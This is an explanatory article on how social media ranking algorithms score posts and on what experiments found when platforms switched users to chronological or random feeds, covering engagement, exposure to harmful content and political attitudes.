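# What happened when platforms weakened or redirected their ranking algorithms, and what it suggests about limits on AI systems

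## How ranking algorithms work and how they can be weakened or redirected

Ranking algorithms choose which posts and videos each person sees on a social media platform, and in what order. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, LinkedIn and X all use them because they have far more to show than anyone could look at in one sitting. Each algorithm is built around a ranking optimizer, which scores the candidate items for one user and shows the highest-scoring ones first. The scores depend mostly on predicted engagement. Engagement means anything a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching it.

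Many platforms began with simpler feeds, often listing posts by time. Instagram and Twitter (now X) began ranking posts by predicted engagement in 2016, and Reddit did so in 2021, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the record of a workshop where academics met staff from seven platforms. Since these changes, several companies have turned this ranking off for some users, changed what it optimizes, or moved harmful posts down the feed, and have compared the results with an unchanged group. AI developers and governments face a related choice when they consider restricting what an AI system can do or how hard it optimizes.

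### From candidate posts to a score

When someone opened Facebook in 2021, the system first gathered more than a thousand posts from friends, groups and pages, both those shared since the last visit and older ones the user had missed. A lightweight model cut these to about 500. Larger neural networks then scored each of the 500 separately, and a final pass adjusted the order to avoid, for instance, showing many videos in a row. *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (Lada, Wang and Yan, 2021) describes all this as happening while the app loads.

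Instagram's Explore page draws on billions of items, so it narrows them in stages. Meta's *Scaling Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023) describes a pair of neural networks that turn each user and each item into a list of numbers. They are trained so that a user's list is close to the lists of items the user is likely to engage with, and the closest items become candidates. A light model then predicts which candidates a heavier model would rank highest, and the heavier model ranks the 100 items that score highest in that prediction. A platform that changes only its final formula is therefore still ranking a pool that earlier stages picked for predicted engagement.

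The heavier models produce predictions about one user and one item. Facebook's feed has over 100 such models, according to Meta, covering how likely the user is to comment, to share, to watch a video and for how long, or to hide the post. These predictions often disagree, so the platform needs a value function, a formula that turns them into a single number. The usual form is a weighted sum:

score = (weight₁ × probability₁) + (weight₂ × probability₂) + … − penalties

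On Explore, the sum adds the chances of a click and a like and subtracts the chance that the user will ask to see less of such content. *SurvEval* (2026), which proposes a new model for reordering lists, still values an item as a weighted sum of separate estimates. Online shops also use weighted sums. In *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026), the weights on clicks, additions to the basket, purchases and relevance to the search must add up to one, so increasing the weight on engagement means reducing the weight on another term.

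X published the working weights of its ranking algorithm in August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link, against −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. Each weight multiplies the probability that this particular viewer will take that action. The number of people who have already liked or reported the post is not part of the sum, so readers who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were mistaken. X's developers explained that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so the report term subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds.

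When a weighted sum ranks posts, only the ratios between the weights affect the order, and X keeps changing them. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the published code from early December, reports a weight of −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like. The penalty had grown since August, but it had fallen from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times.

Value functions can also include terms other than engagement. One such term is a quality signal, a score for an item that does not depend on who views it, such as a toxicity score. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* lists a current example, a rating of how informative a post is, produced entirely by a large language model. Another term comes from item surveys, which ask users about one post or video, for example whether it was worth their time. Few people see these surveys, so platforms train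 a model on the answers to predict each user's response to each item. The predictions are rough. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which would explain about 4% of the variation in those answers.

### Weakening, redirecting and demotion

Two hypothetical posts show how much a ranking depends on the formula. For a given user, Post A has a 0.10 probability of a like and 0.02 of a comment, and a classifier estimates a 0.01 probability that the post is harmful. Post B is more provocative, with probabilities of 0.06 for a like, 0.08 for a comment and 0.40 for being harmful.

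Suppose the platform gives likes a weight of 1 and comments a weight of 15, a ratio similar to the one Facebook adopted in 2018. Post A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.02 = 0.40. Post B scores 0.06 + 15 × 0.08 = 1.26 and appears first.

Weakening a ranking algorithm means removing or diluting the optimizer, so that the feed is less fitted to any objective. A chronological feed, for example, puts the newer post first. If timing is unrelated to content, B comes first half the time. The average probability of harm in the top slot then falls from 0.40 to about 0.21, and the probability of a comment on the top post falls from 0.08 to 0.05.

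Redirecting a ranking algorithm changes what it optimizes without weakening the optimization. With the comment weight at 0, A ranks above B, 0.10 to 0.06. The weight has to be cut substantially to have this effect, because B stays ahead at any comment weight above two-thirds.

Demotion lowers the scores of items that a classifier predicts are harmful or low quality, without deleting them. With the original weights and a harm penalty of 3, A scores 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37 and B scores 1.26 − 1.20 = 0.06. With a penalty of 2, B would still rank first.

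Redirecting and demotion both put post A first, so telling them apart requires a third post. Post C is harmless and starts conversations, with values of 0.05 for a like, 0.06 for a comment and 0.01 for harm.

| Version of the ranking | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights (like 1, comment 15) | 0.40 | 1.26 | 0.95 | B, C, A |
| Weakened: chronological | – | – | – | Newest first |
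| Redirected: comment weight 0 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | A, B, C |
| Demotion: original weights, harm penalty 3 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.92 | C, A, B |

Dropping comments from the formula moves the harmless conversation to the bottom and leaves the harmful post in the middle, because the new formula doesn't account for harm. Demotion is more precise, but it depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier had given B a 0.10 probability of harm, B would have scored 0.96 and kept first place.

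A platform may demote items after computing the sum. Explore, for example, has a final reranking step that can filter out or lower items based on their harm-related scores.

### Four senses of "maximize"

Critics often say that platforms maximize engagement. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can refer to any of four levels of objective.

| Level | How the platform uses it | Typical measures |
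|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Managers set it as a target for a team or the whole company | Daily users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
| Holdout goal | A team compares users who received its changes with a group that did not, usually over 6 to 12 months | Difference in daily users, views or quality |
| Launch test | A team runs an experiment, usually for one to two weeks, to decide whether to release a change | Difference in clicks, views or quality |
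| Value function | The optimizer computes it for every user and item | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

Teams' targets can differ from what company leaders want. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that leaders mostly care about retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, and would generally give up a good deal of engagement for a small gain in retention. Individual teams still often have short-run engagement targets. The Knight-Georgetown Institute adds that many employees' performance measures and incentives depend strongly on engagement metrics, which also pushes design toward engagement.

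Part of the reason is that retention is hard to measure, since it changes slowly and by small amounts, while clicks and likes respond within days. The workshop participants knew of no agreed method for finding the weights that maximize retention. On Explore, engineers can tune the weights with an automated search that raises one chosen metric while keeping others from falling past set limits, but even that search can take more than a month. The objective used in the value function is therefore often a proxy for retention, which is itself a proxy for something else.

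### Engagement as a proxy for value

People engage with things they do not value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) notes that a user may reply to a post out of anger, click to find out what a vague headline means, or watch one more video out of temptation. Optimizing for engagement therefore tends to follow Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which states that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

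*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) models how this happens in ranking. It defines an item's true value as what the user would think of it on reflection. Predicted engagement depends on that value, but also on the user's bias towards reacting to that kind of item, noise from limited data, and the effort producers put into provoking the reaction. An optimizer that picks the items with the highest predicted engagement will therefore favour those for which bias, noise or producer effort is large.

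How much harm a ranking algorithm does by optimizing a proxy for value depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose an algorithm ranks 1,000 posts by a score equal to each post's value to the user plus an error, and that value and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. On average, the top-scoring post will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean in value, compared with about 3.2 for the most valuable post and zero for a random pick. Weakening the optimizer would therefore make the user worse off, even though the proxy is imperfect. But if errors are occasionally enormous, or if the posts that provoke the most reaction are also the ones people value least, the top-ranked posts can be worse than a random pick.

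Evidence from platforms suggests that the second situation occurs. An internal Facebook analysis in 2019 found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, then compared each user's feed of followed accounts with their algorithmic feed. It found that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values. However, Epstein concedes in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) that reranking by stated values could produce feeds that merely echo a person's tastes.

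Cunningham also warns against treating all objectionable content as a failure of the proxy. Clickbait and spam get clicks but then drive people away, so a platform that demotes them can gain users. Nudity, hate speech and partisan attacks often attract people and keep them, and users often rate such content fairly favourably when platforms ask about it. Ranking by a better measure of what users want would demote clickbait but might not demote hate speech, since much of the harm falls on people other than the viewer.

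### Short tests and long holdouts

Platforms measure the effect of a ranking change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. The result can depend on how long the comparison runs. Facebook kept one random group on a value function with fewer quality terms, so these users saw more clickbait and more pages built to carry ads. After a month they were more active by most metrics and were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube made the opposite kind of change when it lowered the scores of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout, a random group that didn't get the change.

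A two-week launch test would probably have shown a loss from the quality terms in both cases. Short tests measure how people react to the items in front of them, but they are poor at detecting a slow loss of interest, because someone can click on every piece of bait and still open the app a little less each month. Early losses do not usually reverse, however. Cunningham and colleagues report that users in long-running chronological groups stayed less active for months or years.

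Long holdouts make it hard to isolate the effect of any one change. If a group goes a year without changes, the final difference between it and other users reflects all of that year's changes combined.

### What treating a few users misses

Running an experiment for longer doesn't solve another problem, which is that a typical experiment includes only a small share of users. It measures how viewers respond to the existing supply of posts, but not how that supply would shift if the platform changed the algorithm for everyone. Suppose a platform sets the comment weight to zero for 1% of users, and this halves the reach of provocative posts among them. Someone who writes such posts loses about 0.5% of their audience and has no reason to write differently. If the platform made the same change for everyone, the loss would be 50%, and many creators would adapt or leave.

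Friends cause a similar problem. If treated users comment less, their friends in the comparison group receive fewer replies and may post less themselves. Activity then falls in both groups, so the difference between them understates the effect. The error can also go in the other direction, because treated users still see posts that untreated friends wrote to attract comments, and a full change might reduce the number of those posts. Facebook's own models account for such effects. One predicts how many further comments a post will attract if the user comments on it or shares it, and another predicts whether a user's reaction will encourage a page's owner to post more.

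The long-running experiments with chronological feeds that platforms described at the workshop measured effects only on viewers, not on producers or peers. Changing the feed for a whole country or network of friends at once would capture more of the response, but it would leave few similar groups to compare.

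## Replacing the ranked feed with a chronological one

A chronological feed has no ranking optimizer, but it is less arbitrary than a random feed because users still choose which accounts to follow. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter have given chronological feeds to some users and compared them with users of the ranked feed, and academics have run a similar trial on X without the company's help. In most of the trials, people used the platform less without ranking. The results differed on whether people saw less harmful material, and the trial on X found no change in well-being.

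Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms usually left some quality filters and diversity rules in place for users given chronological feeds, and they describe Facebook's test feeds in 2018 and 2020 as "semi-chronological". The comparison groups kept the full ranking system, which penalizes clickbait and misinformation as well as predicting engagement. A difference between the groups therefore reflects the combined effect of removing several parts of the ranking system, not just engagement prediction.

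### Facebook's tests in 2014 and 2018

Facebook has used software to order its feed since 2009. In a 2014 internal report, "Feed ranking is good", company researchers wrote that users who saw a plain chronological list of their friends' posts spent less time in the feed, posted less, interacted less and logged in less often. This account comes from ETCentric's *Automated News Feed May Be Good for Facebook and Users* (2021), which summarizes a Washington Post article on leaked documents. The drop in logins means retention fell as well as engagement.

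In February 2018 a Facebook researcher turned off almost all ranking for 0.05% of users, or roughly a million people. Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* relays the findings from the reporter Alex Kantrowitz, who had seen the internal write-up. Engagement dropped significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They saw more posts from Facebook Groups and twice as many from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. The researcher wrote that Facebook normally reduced the distribution of those page posts "massively" because users kept complaining about their quality. Facebook also earned more from these users, who scrolled past more advertisements.

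Accounts of the 2018 test conflict on time spent. Kantrowitz wrote that people spent more time scrolling through the feed, looking for something interesting, and Techdirt took this to mean they spent more time on the site. Cunningham and colleagues, citing a leaked 2018 document that apparently concerns the same test, report that time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

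Both observations can be true, because scrolling is only part of what people do on Facebook, and someone who finds little to read scrolls faster. Suppose total time falls by 3% but users scroll past 10% more posts per minute. They then scroll past about 7% more posts, and about 7% more advertisements if those appear at fixed intervals.

Techdirt's stronger conclusion, that total time rose, is probably wrong. Usage and engagement drop immediately wherever Facebook disables ranking, according to an internal presentation from May 2018 reported in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin. The 2014 report and a three-month trial in 2020 also found that people spent less time. The extra advertising income may therefore have been temporary, and Techdirt acknowledges that annoyed users might eventually leave.

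The same presentation, a Facebook employee's "Is Ranking Good?", suggests one reason why an unranked Facebook feed is unpopular. It argues that good ranking removes almost any downside to adding a friend, because people with no shared interests will rarely see each other's posts. Adding someone comes to mean "I might conceivably care about something you share someday", and friend lists fill up with people whose posts the user rarely wants. When Facebook removes the ranking, users see everything posted by friends they added while ranking was filtering their feed. Someone who had always had a chronological feed might have kept a shorter list and liked the feed better. The trials measure the effect of taking ranking away from people who are used to it, and they may exaggerate how much worse a platform would be if it had never ranked posts.

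### Twitter's long holdout

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a holdout group on the chronological feed. Bandy and Lazovich reported in a 2022 paper, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, that this group had about 38% fewer impressions a day than other users. An impression is one post appearing on one person's screen. The gap was still there years after the change.

The chronological group also had a rate of "marginally abusive" impressions about 8% higher. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a higher share of what people saw. Users in the chronological group saw about 62 posts for every 100 that users of the ranked feed saw. If the abusive share was 8% higher, they saw 0.62 × 1.08 = 0.67 times as many abusive posts, or about a third fewer per day.

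The share of posts that are abusive is the better measure of how hostile Twitter feels to a reader, and by that measure the chronological feed was slightly worse. If each abusive post does some damage of its own, the total number matters more. Users saw fewer abusive posts in the chronological feed, though they could get much the same benefit by reading a third less of the ranked feed.

### The 2020 election study

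The largest academic study of chronological feeds took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to switch a sample of users from the default ranking to a reverse chronological feed, and followed them for three months. Cunningham and colleagues report that time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. The Facebook drop is much larger than the 3% from 2018, as one would expect if the 2018 decline had continued after the tenth day. The participants also differed, since those in 2020 had agreed to take part in a study.

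With chronological feeds, people on both platforms saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, whose share of impressions rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But on Facebook, people also saw less content that was uncivil or contained slurs, and more from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views* reports that hateful and intolerant content fell by almost half.

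The lower use does not cancel out the higher share of untrustworthy posts. If the number of posts people saw fell in proportion to the time they spent, a Facebook user on the chronological feed saw 0.80 × 1.70 = 1.36 times as many untrustworthy posts in total as one on the ranked feed. On Instagram the figure is 0.90 × 1.20 = 1.08. The increases would be larger if people scrolled faster, as they seem to have done in 2018.

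After three months, Guess and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in how polarized they were on issues, how much they disliked the other party (affective polarization), or how much they knew about politics.

An experiment that measured people's reactions to individual tweets did find an effect on feelings about the other side. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes how Twitter users read tweets from either their engagement-ranked timeline or a chronological one, and after each tweet reported how they felt about their own political group and the opposing one. Tweets from the ranked timeline left people feeling warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other. They reported these feelings immediately after reading, whereas Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes weeks or months later.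 The reactions may fade before then, or they could accumulate too slowly for a three-month study to detect.

### Why untrustworthy content rose while uncivil content fell

Switching to a chronological feed increased one kind of bad content and reduced another because it removed two effects of Facebook's ranking. The ranking had promoted posts that people were likely to react to, and it had demoted sources that repeatedly shared misinformation, as Platformer notes.

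The invented figures below show how this could produce results close to those of the 2020 study. They compare how many people a type of content reaches in the ranked feed with how many it would reach in a chronological one.

| Type of content | Effect of engagement ranking | Effect of quality filters | Reach in ranked feed (chronological = 1) | Change when ranking is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
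| Untrustworthy | × 1.5 | × 0.4 | 0.60 | +67% |
| Uncivil | × 2.0 | × 0.95 | 1.90 | −47% |

In this example, engagement ranking favours both untrustworthy and uncivil content. Untrustworthy content spreads less in the ranked feed than in the chronological one only because the filters against it are strong. The filters against incivility are too weak to offset the boost that ranking gives it.

The trial measures only the combined effect, so it cannot confirm that these are the right factors. Untrustworthy posts would show the same 67% increase if engagement ranking had no effect on them and the filters multiplied their reach by 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues make this point about all such comparisons, including Twitter's. When the ranked feed also ranks on quality, finding more bad content in the chronological feed does not show that engagement ranking is good at avoiding bad content. Most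 of the other evidence they collected shows a negative relationship between engagement and quality. A platform in the first half of the 2020s could therefore have ranked by engagement and still shown less misinformation than a chronological feed, if its filters were good enough.

A third factor is how often each account posts. Suppose someone follows 20 friends who each post every other day and five brands that each post six times a day. The friends produce 10 posts a day and the brands 30. If this person reads 20 posts, a chronological feed will show about 15 from brands and five from friends, while a ranked feed could show all 10 from friends. A source that publishes dubious stories all day benefits from a chronological feed in the same way.

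News organizations post a lot, and data from X fit this pattern. In 2023, news outlets accounted for about 27% of the first 100 posts in users' chronological feeds and 11% in their ranked feeds. Frequent posting by news outlets could also explain part of the rise in political content on Facebook and Instagram, though the X figures also reflect anything else its algorithm did to news.

### Switching ranking on and off at X

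The X figures come from a trial reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Most earlier trials took ranking away from people who already had it. This trial also gave ranking to people who had been using a chronological feed. That was possible because X let users choose between a chronological "Following" tab and a ranked "For you" tab, which reordered posts and added some from accounts the user didn't follow.

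The polling company YouGov recruited American adults who used X at least several times a month. Before the trial, 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, and 85% said they had used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

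This design creates two separate experiments. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the researchers compared those who switched to the ranked feed with those who stayed. Among people who started on the ranked feed, they compared those who switched to the chronological feed with those who stayed.

| Outcome, in standard deviations | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
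| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Low well-being | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Share of followed accounts that are conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 (not significant) |

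The engagement measure combines survey answers about how participants used X. In one answer, 82% of the people who switched to the ranked feed said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The estimated effect of losing ranking was smaller, but the trial doesn't show that the two effects differ in size. The 95% confidence interval is 0.03 to 0.25 for the increase in engagement from gaining ranking, and slightly below zero to 0.12 for the decrease from losing it, so an increase and a decrease of about 0.1 each would fit the data.

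The political results are more clearly lopsided. People switched to the ranked feed gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasize, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable (25% against 20%) and less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. People switched to the chronological feed moved an estimated 0.02 standard deviations in the conservative direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.05. If turning ranking off had reversed the effect of turning it on, they would have moved 0.12 in the liberal direction.

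Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. They found that X's ranked feed contained more conservative posts and more posts by political activists than the chronological one. People who switched to the ranked feed came across conservative activists and began following them. Those follows last, and they also affect what appears in the chronological feed.

To test this, the researchers examined the chronological feeds of people who had spent the trial on the ranked feed. Ranking cannot directly affect these feeds, since they only contain posts from followed accounts. Conservative accounts still made up a larger share of them than of the feeds of people who had never left the chronological setting. The difference was 9 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%.

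Long-time users of the ranked feed had already built up their follow lists. When the researchers switched ranking off, these users saw more posts from news outlets and fewer from liberal activists, but they kept following the same kinds of accounts and their opinions did not change. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect on Facebook and Instagram. They only tested switching ranking off, and by then years of ranking might already have influenced whom people followed. This explanation also fits a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less polarized, since deactivation removes the followed accounts from view along with the ranking.

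The asymmetry may instead come from differences between the two groups. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were on average slightly older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, and the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that reweighting cannot correct for traits they didn't measure, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people choose and how they respond to a new one. The data on followed accounts are also more limited than the rest, because only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed shared their account names.

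The political direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023 and could differ under another owner or algorithm, but the mechanism is more general. Any ranking optimizer that recommends accounts, channels or groups creates connections that remain after it is switched off. Weakening an optimizer may therefore reduce its effects less than never having used it would, and a trial that only switches ranking off will tend to underestimate the effect ranking has already had.

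### A simulated chronological feed for everyone

All of these trials changed the feed for a small fraction of users, so they could not show what would happen to public debate if everyone switched. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello tried to estimate this with a simulation in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026). They used posts by politicians and news outlets on Italian Twitter from 2018 to 2022, along with the retweets of those posts.

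For each month, their model first determines how many of each account's posts a user sees, then how many of those the user retweets. In the ranked version, users see more posts from accounts that similar people retweet. In the chronological version, they see posts only from accounts they retweeted the previous month, in proportion to how much each account posts. If a user had retweeted only a newspaper that posts 300 times a month and a politician who posts 100 times, three-quarters of the posts the user sees would come from the newspaper.

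When the simulation gave everyone a chronological feed, retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user per month, although they rose in about a third of the months. Each user's retweets were spread more evenly across accounts. The audiences of different accounts also overlapped more, so the debate was less divided into separate camps. Both changes appeared in every run. Pisani and colleagues also simulated videos warning people about manipulation techniques and prompts to consider whether a post is accurate, but these had far smaller effects on both outcomes. Even when only 10% of users switched to a chronological feed, the separation between camps fell in 86% of runs.

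The model matches some features of the real data well. Across 55 months, its predictions of average retweets had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual figures, though the correlation for the separation between camps was only 0.61. It also makes several assumptions that matter for this question:

- Users see as many posts on the chronological feed as on the ranked one. Twitter's own holdout group saw 38% fewer, so the simulation probably understates the loss of engagement.
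- Politicians and news outlets post exactly as much as they did in reality. The simulation changes the feed for every reader, but no writer responds to the change.
- Users never start retweeting an account that they did not retweet the month before. In the X trial, newly followed accounts were the main way in which ranking had a lasting effect.

The results are most useful for forming a hypothesis about readers. A chronological feed might make a national debate less segregated without changing any individual's opinions, and a trial that surveys individuals would not detect that change. How politicians and publishers would respond is unknown.

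Pisani and colleagues also simulated a redirected ranking that gave less weight to the most similar users and to accounts that post a lot. It raised retweets by 3.8 per user, but it increased diversity and reduced segregation only about a tenth as much as the chronological feed did.

### Whether lower use is a cost or the aim

The most recent figures from a platform come from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who told journalists in Australia in September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). The Australian government was planning at the time to make platforms offer a feed without recommendations. Mosseri said that companies, brands and publishers take over a chronological feed, so creators "get drowned out, and then your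 friends get drowned out even more" (Schoon, 2026, *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*).

The 50% fall in engagement is much larger than the 10% fall in time spent on Instagram in 2020, but "as much as" 50% is the upper end of a range, and engagement and time are different measures. People may keep looking at a feed while liking and commenting on much less of it. The feeds may also differ. A feed limited to followed accounts loses every recommended post from a stranger, which is a greater loss on platforms that rely more on such posts.

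Constantin replies that the Australian government wants the outcome that Mosseri's figures describe. Its bill rests on the view that high engagement and long hours on a platform are themselves the harm, so a large fall in both would be a sign that the policy works. Australia's communications minister, Annika Wells, made a similar argument in a speech, saying that platforms "have been optimized for engagement and for attachment, not for well-being" (quoted in Hutchinson, 2026, *Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback*).

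This answers the point about engagement but not the one about satisfaction. The policy has succeeded if people use Instagram less and are happier with it, but if they use it less because it has become tedious, they have lost something, even if some of them spend the spare time well. The 50% rise in hidden posts on Facebook in 2018 supports Mosseri on satisfaction, since hiding a post is a fairly direct sign that someone did not want to see it.

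Constantin also argues that Instagram created the problem Mosseri describes, because its ranked feed rewarded professional accounts for posting often, and that they will not stop the moment the ranking disappears. That is a fair criticism of trials that last weeks or months. But the crowding might not ease even if everyone switched, because a chronological feed rewards frequent posting even more directly by putting each new post at the top. A platform could limit the number of posts from one account, and many of the "chronological" test feeds already had diversity rules of this kind.

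Averages from these trials are also weak evidence about people who would choose a chronological feed for themselves, because most participants had not asked for one. On X, where the option was easy to find, about a quarter of the participants were already using it before the trial, and they used X more often than the others. Some of them may have valued the things that the average user dislikes. An opt-out lets such people have the feed they prefer without imposing it on anyone else, while making the chronological feed the default would also switch many people who have no strong preference.

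Good evidence on well-being would help settle the dispute. Gauthier and colleagues found no evidence of an effect, and for people who lost the ranked feed, their estimate rules out a change of more than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. But those people hardly reduced their use of X, so the result cannot show whether a drop in use as large as the one Mosseri describes would make people better off.

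## Replacing personal recommendations with random ones

A chronological feed still reflects a user's tastes through the accounts they follow. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment in India that removed this influence too. About 2 million people received randomly drawn posts, while another 6 million kept the usual ranking. People with random posts saw fewer hateful ones, but they spent about a third less time on the platform and shared a larger fraction of the hateful posts they did see.

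### How the experiment worked

The platform, which Kalra calls TipTop to hide its identity, resembles TikTok and has about 200 million monthly users. Most of them view videos and images that influencers make, and rarely post or follow anyone. They share posts through WhatsApp, so a hateful post can reach private chats among people who never use TipTop.

TipTop's algorithm learns a set of preference weights for each user and a matching set of attributes for each post, then combines the two to predict engagement. A user with a weight of 0.9 on politics and 0.2 on greetings, for example, would see political posts first. For the treated users, TipTop replaced these weights every day with random numbers close to the average user's, but didn't change the supply of posts or the rest of the app. If the average weights were 0.3 on politics and 0.6 on greetings, the same user would then see greetings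 first.

Random recommendations isolate the effect of personalization better than a chronological feed does, because the user's past choices no longer affect what appears. Users who received them also had little influence on the comparison group, since few people on TipTop follow each other. Kalra didn't have to recruit volunteers, unlike the researchers in the 2020 election study. TipTop's terms of service allow such experiments, and users didn't know they were in one.

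However, "random" is slightly misleading, because weights close to the average give everyone a similar feed. The posts in that feed had about 58% fewer views than those in the ranked feed. Treated users therefore lost popular posts as well as posts suited to them, and some of the fall in use may be due to duller content.

### Results after one month

The experiment ran from February to December 2023, but Kalra's usage results cover only the first month. They come from 231,814 Hindi-language users who had viewed at least 200 posts in December 2022.

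| Average per user in one month | Usual ranking | Change with random posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hours on the platform | 7.1 | −35% |
| Posts viewed | 247 | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | 0.040 | +18% |

Total time fell more than the number of posts viewed because people spent about a quarter less time on each post. Facebook users similarly scrolled faster without ranking in 2018. The estimate of the drop in total time is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 52%.

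Two changes of similar size produced the 27% fall in toxic posts viewed. People viewed 14% fewer posts overall, and the toxic share of what they viewed fell from 7.6% to 6.5%, also a drop of about 14%. Users of the ranked feed could have had roughly half of that reduction by viewing fewer posts.

Kalra counted a post as toxic if Perspective, a text classifier from Google, scored it above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cut-off in the plan for the experiment, *Algorithmic Drivers of Hate Speech on Social Media* (Kalra, 2023), was 0.3. The lower cut-off misses fewer hateful posts but flags more that are harmless or only mildly rude. The choice affects the result, because at a cut-off of 0.4 the toxic share of what people viewed rose slightly under random delivery, from about 0.30% to 0.33%. Random delivery mainly reduced exposure to milder toxicity, and there is little sign that it made the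 worst posts rarer.

The rise in the chance of sharing a toxic post also depends on how it is calculated. Kalra gets 18% by averaging each user's own rate, but dividing the group's total toxic shares by its total toxic views gives a rise of about 10%. Kalra takes the increase as evidence that people seek out what they like. Users did search more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.004% of shares, far too few to explain the increase. A simpler explanation is that the average user shares about one toxic post every two months, and someone who wants to forward one can find it as easily among 14 toxic posts as among 19.

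### Heavy and light viewers of toxic posts

The averages combine users with very different results. Kalra divided the users into five groups by how much of their feed had been toxic before the experiment.

| Toxic share of earlier feed | Toxic posts viewed, usual ranking | Change in toxic posts viewed | Change in all posts viewed | Change in toxic posts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 9.6 | +3.4 (+35%) | 0% | +3% (not significant) |
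| Second | 15.0 | +0.7 (+5%) | −6% | −9% (not significant) |
| Middle | 21.2 | −5.0 (−24%) | −17% | −16% |
| Fourth | 28.0 | −9.3 (−33%) | −14% | −27% |
| Highest fifth | 37.6 | −18.6 (−49%) | −23% | −34% |

Random delivery moved everyone's feed towards the average. That halved exposure for the heaviest viewers of toxic posts, but people whose personal feed had mostly kept such posts away saw about three more a month. These people didn't share more toxic posts, and they viewed as many posts overall as before, though they spent 25% less time on the platform. Randomizing everyone's feed would therefore expose the people least interested in toxic posts to more of them. Randomizing only the heavy viewers' feeds would avoid this, but TipTop would not single out users or posts by toxicity because it wanted to stay politically neutral.

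The paper now has a new title, and Kalra's CV still listed it as a working paper in April 2026. The abstract for a February talk, Oxford Internet Institute's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour* (2026), repeats the 27% figure and attributes it mainly to lower use by people more interested in toxic content. The 2025 results only partly support this. In the highest fifth, the number of posts viewed fell by 23%, but the toxic share of the average user's views fell by 28%, so the change in the feed mattered at least as much as the drop in use.

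Some of the lost viewing may have moved to other apps. In a survey of 8,387 users after the experiment, treated users with a greater interest in toxic posts reported spending more time on other video apps. The evidence is fairly weak (p = 0.06), and the survey didn't measure what they watched there. Treated users with less interest in toxic posts didn't report this increase. Kalra suggests that many of them came for "good morning" greetings to forward on WhatsApp, which other apps don't offer in the same form, whereas political content is easy to find on them.

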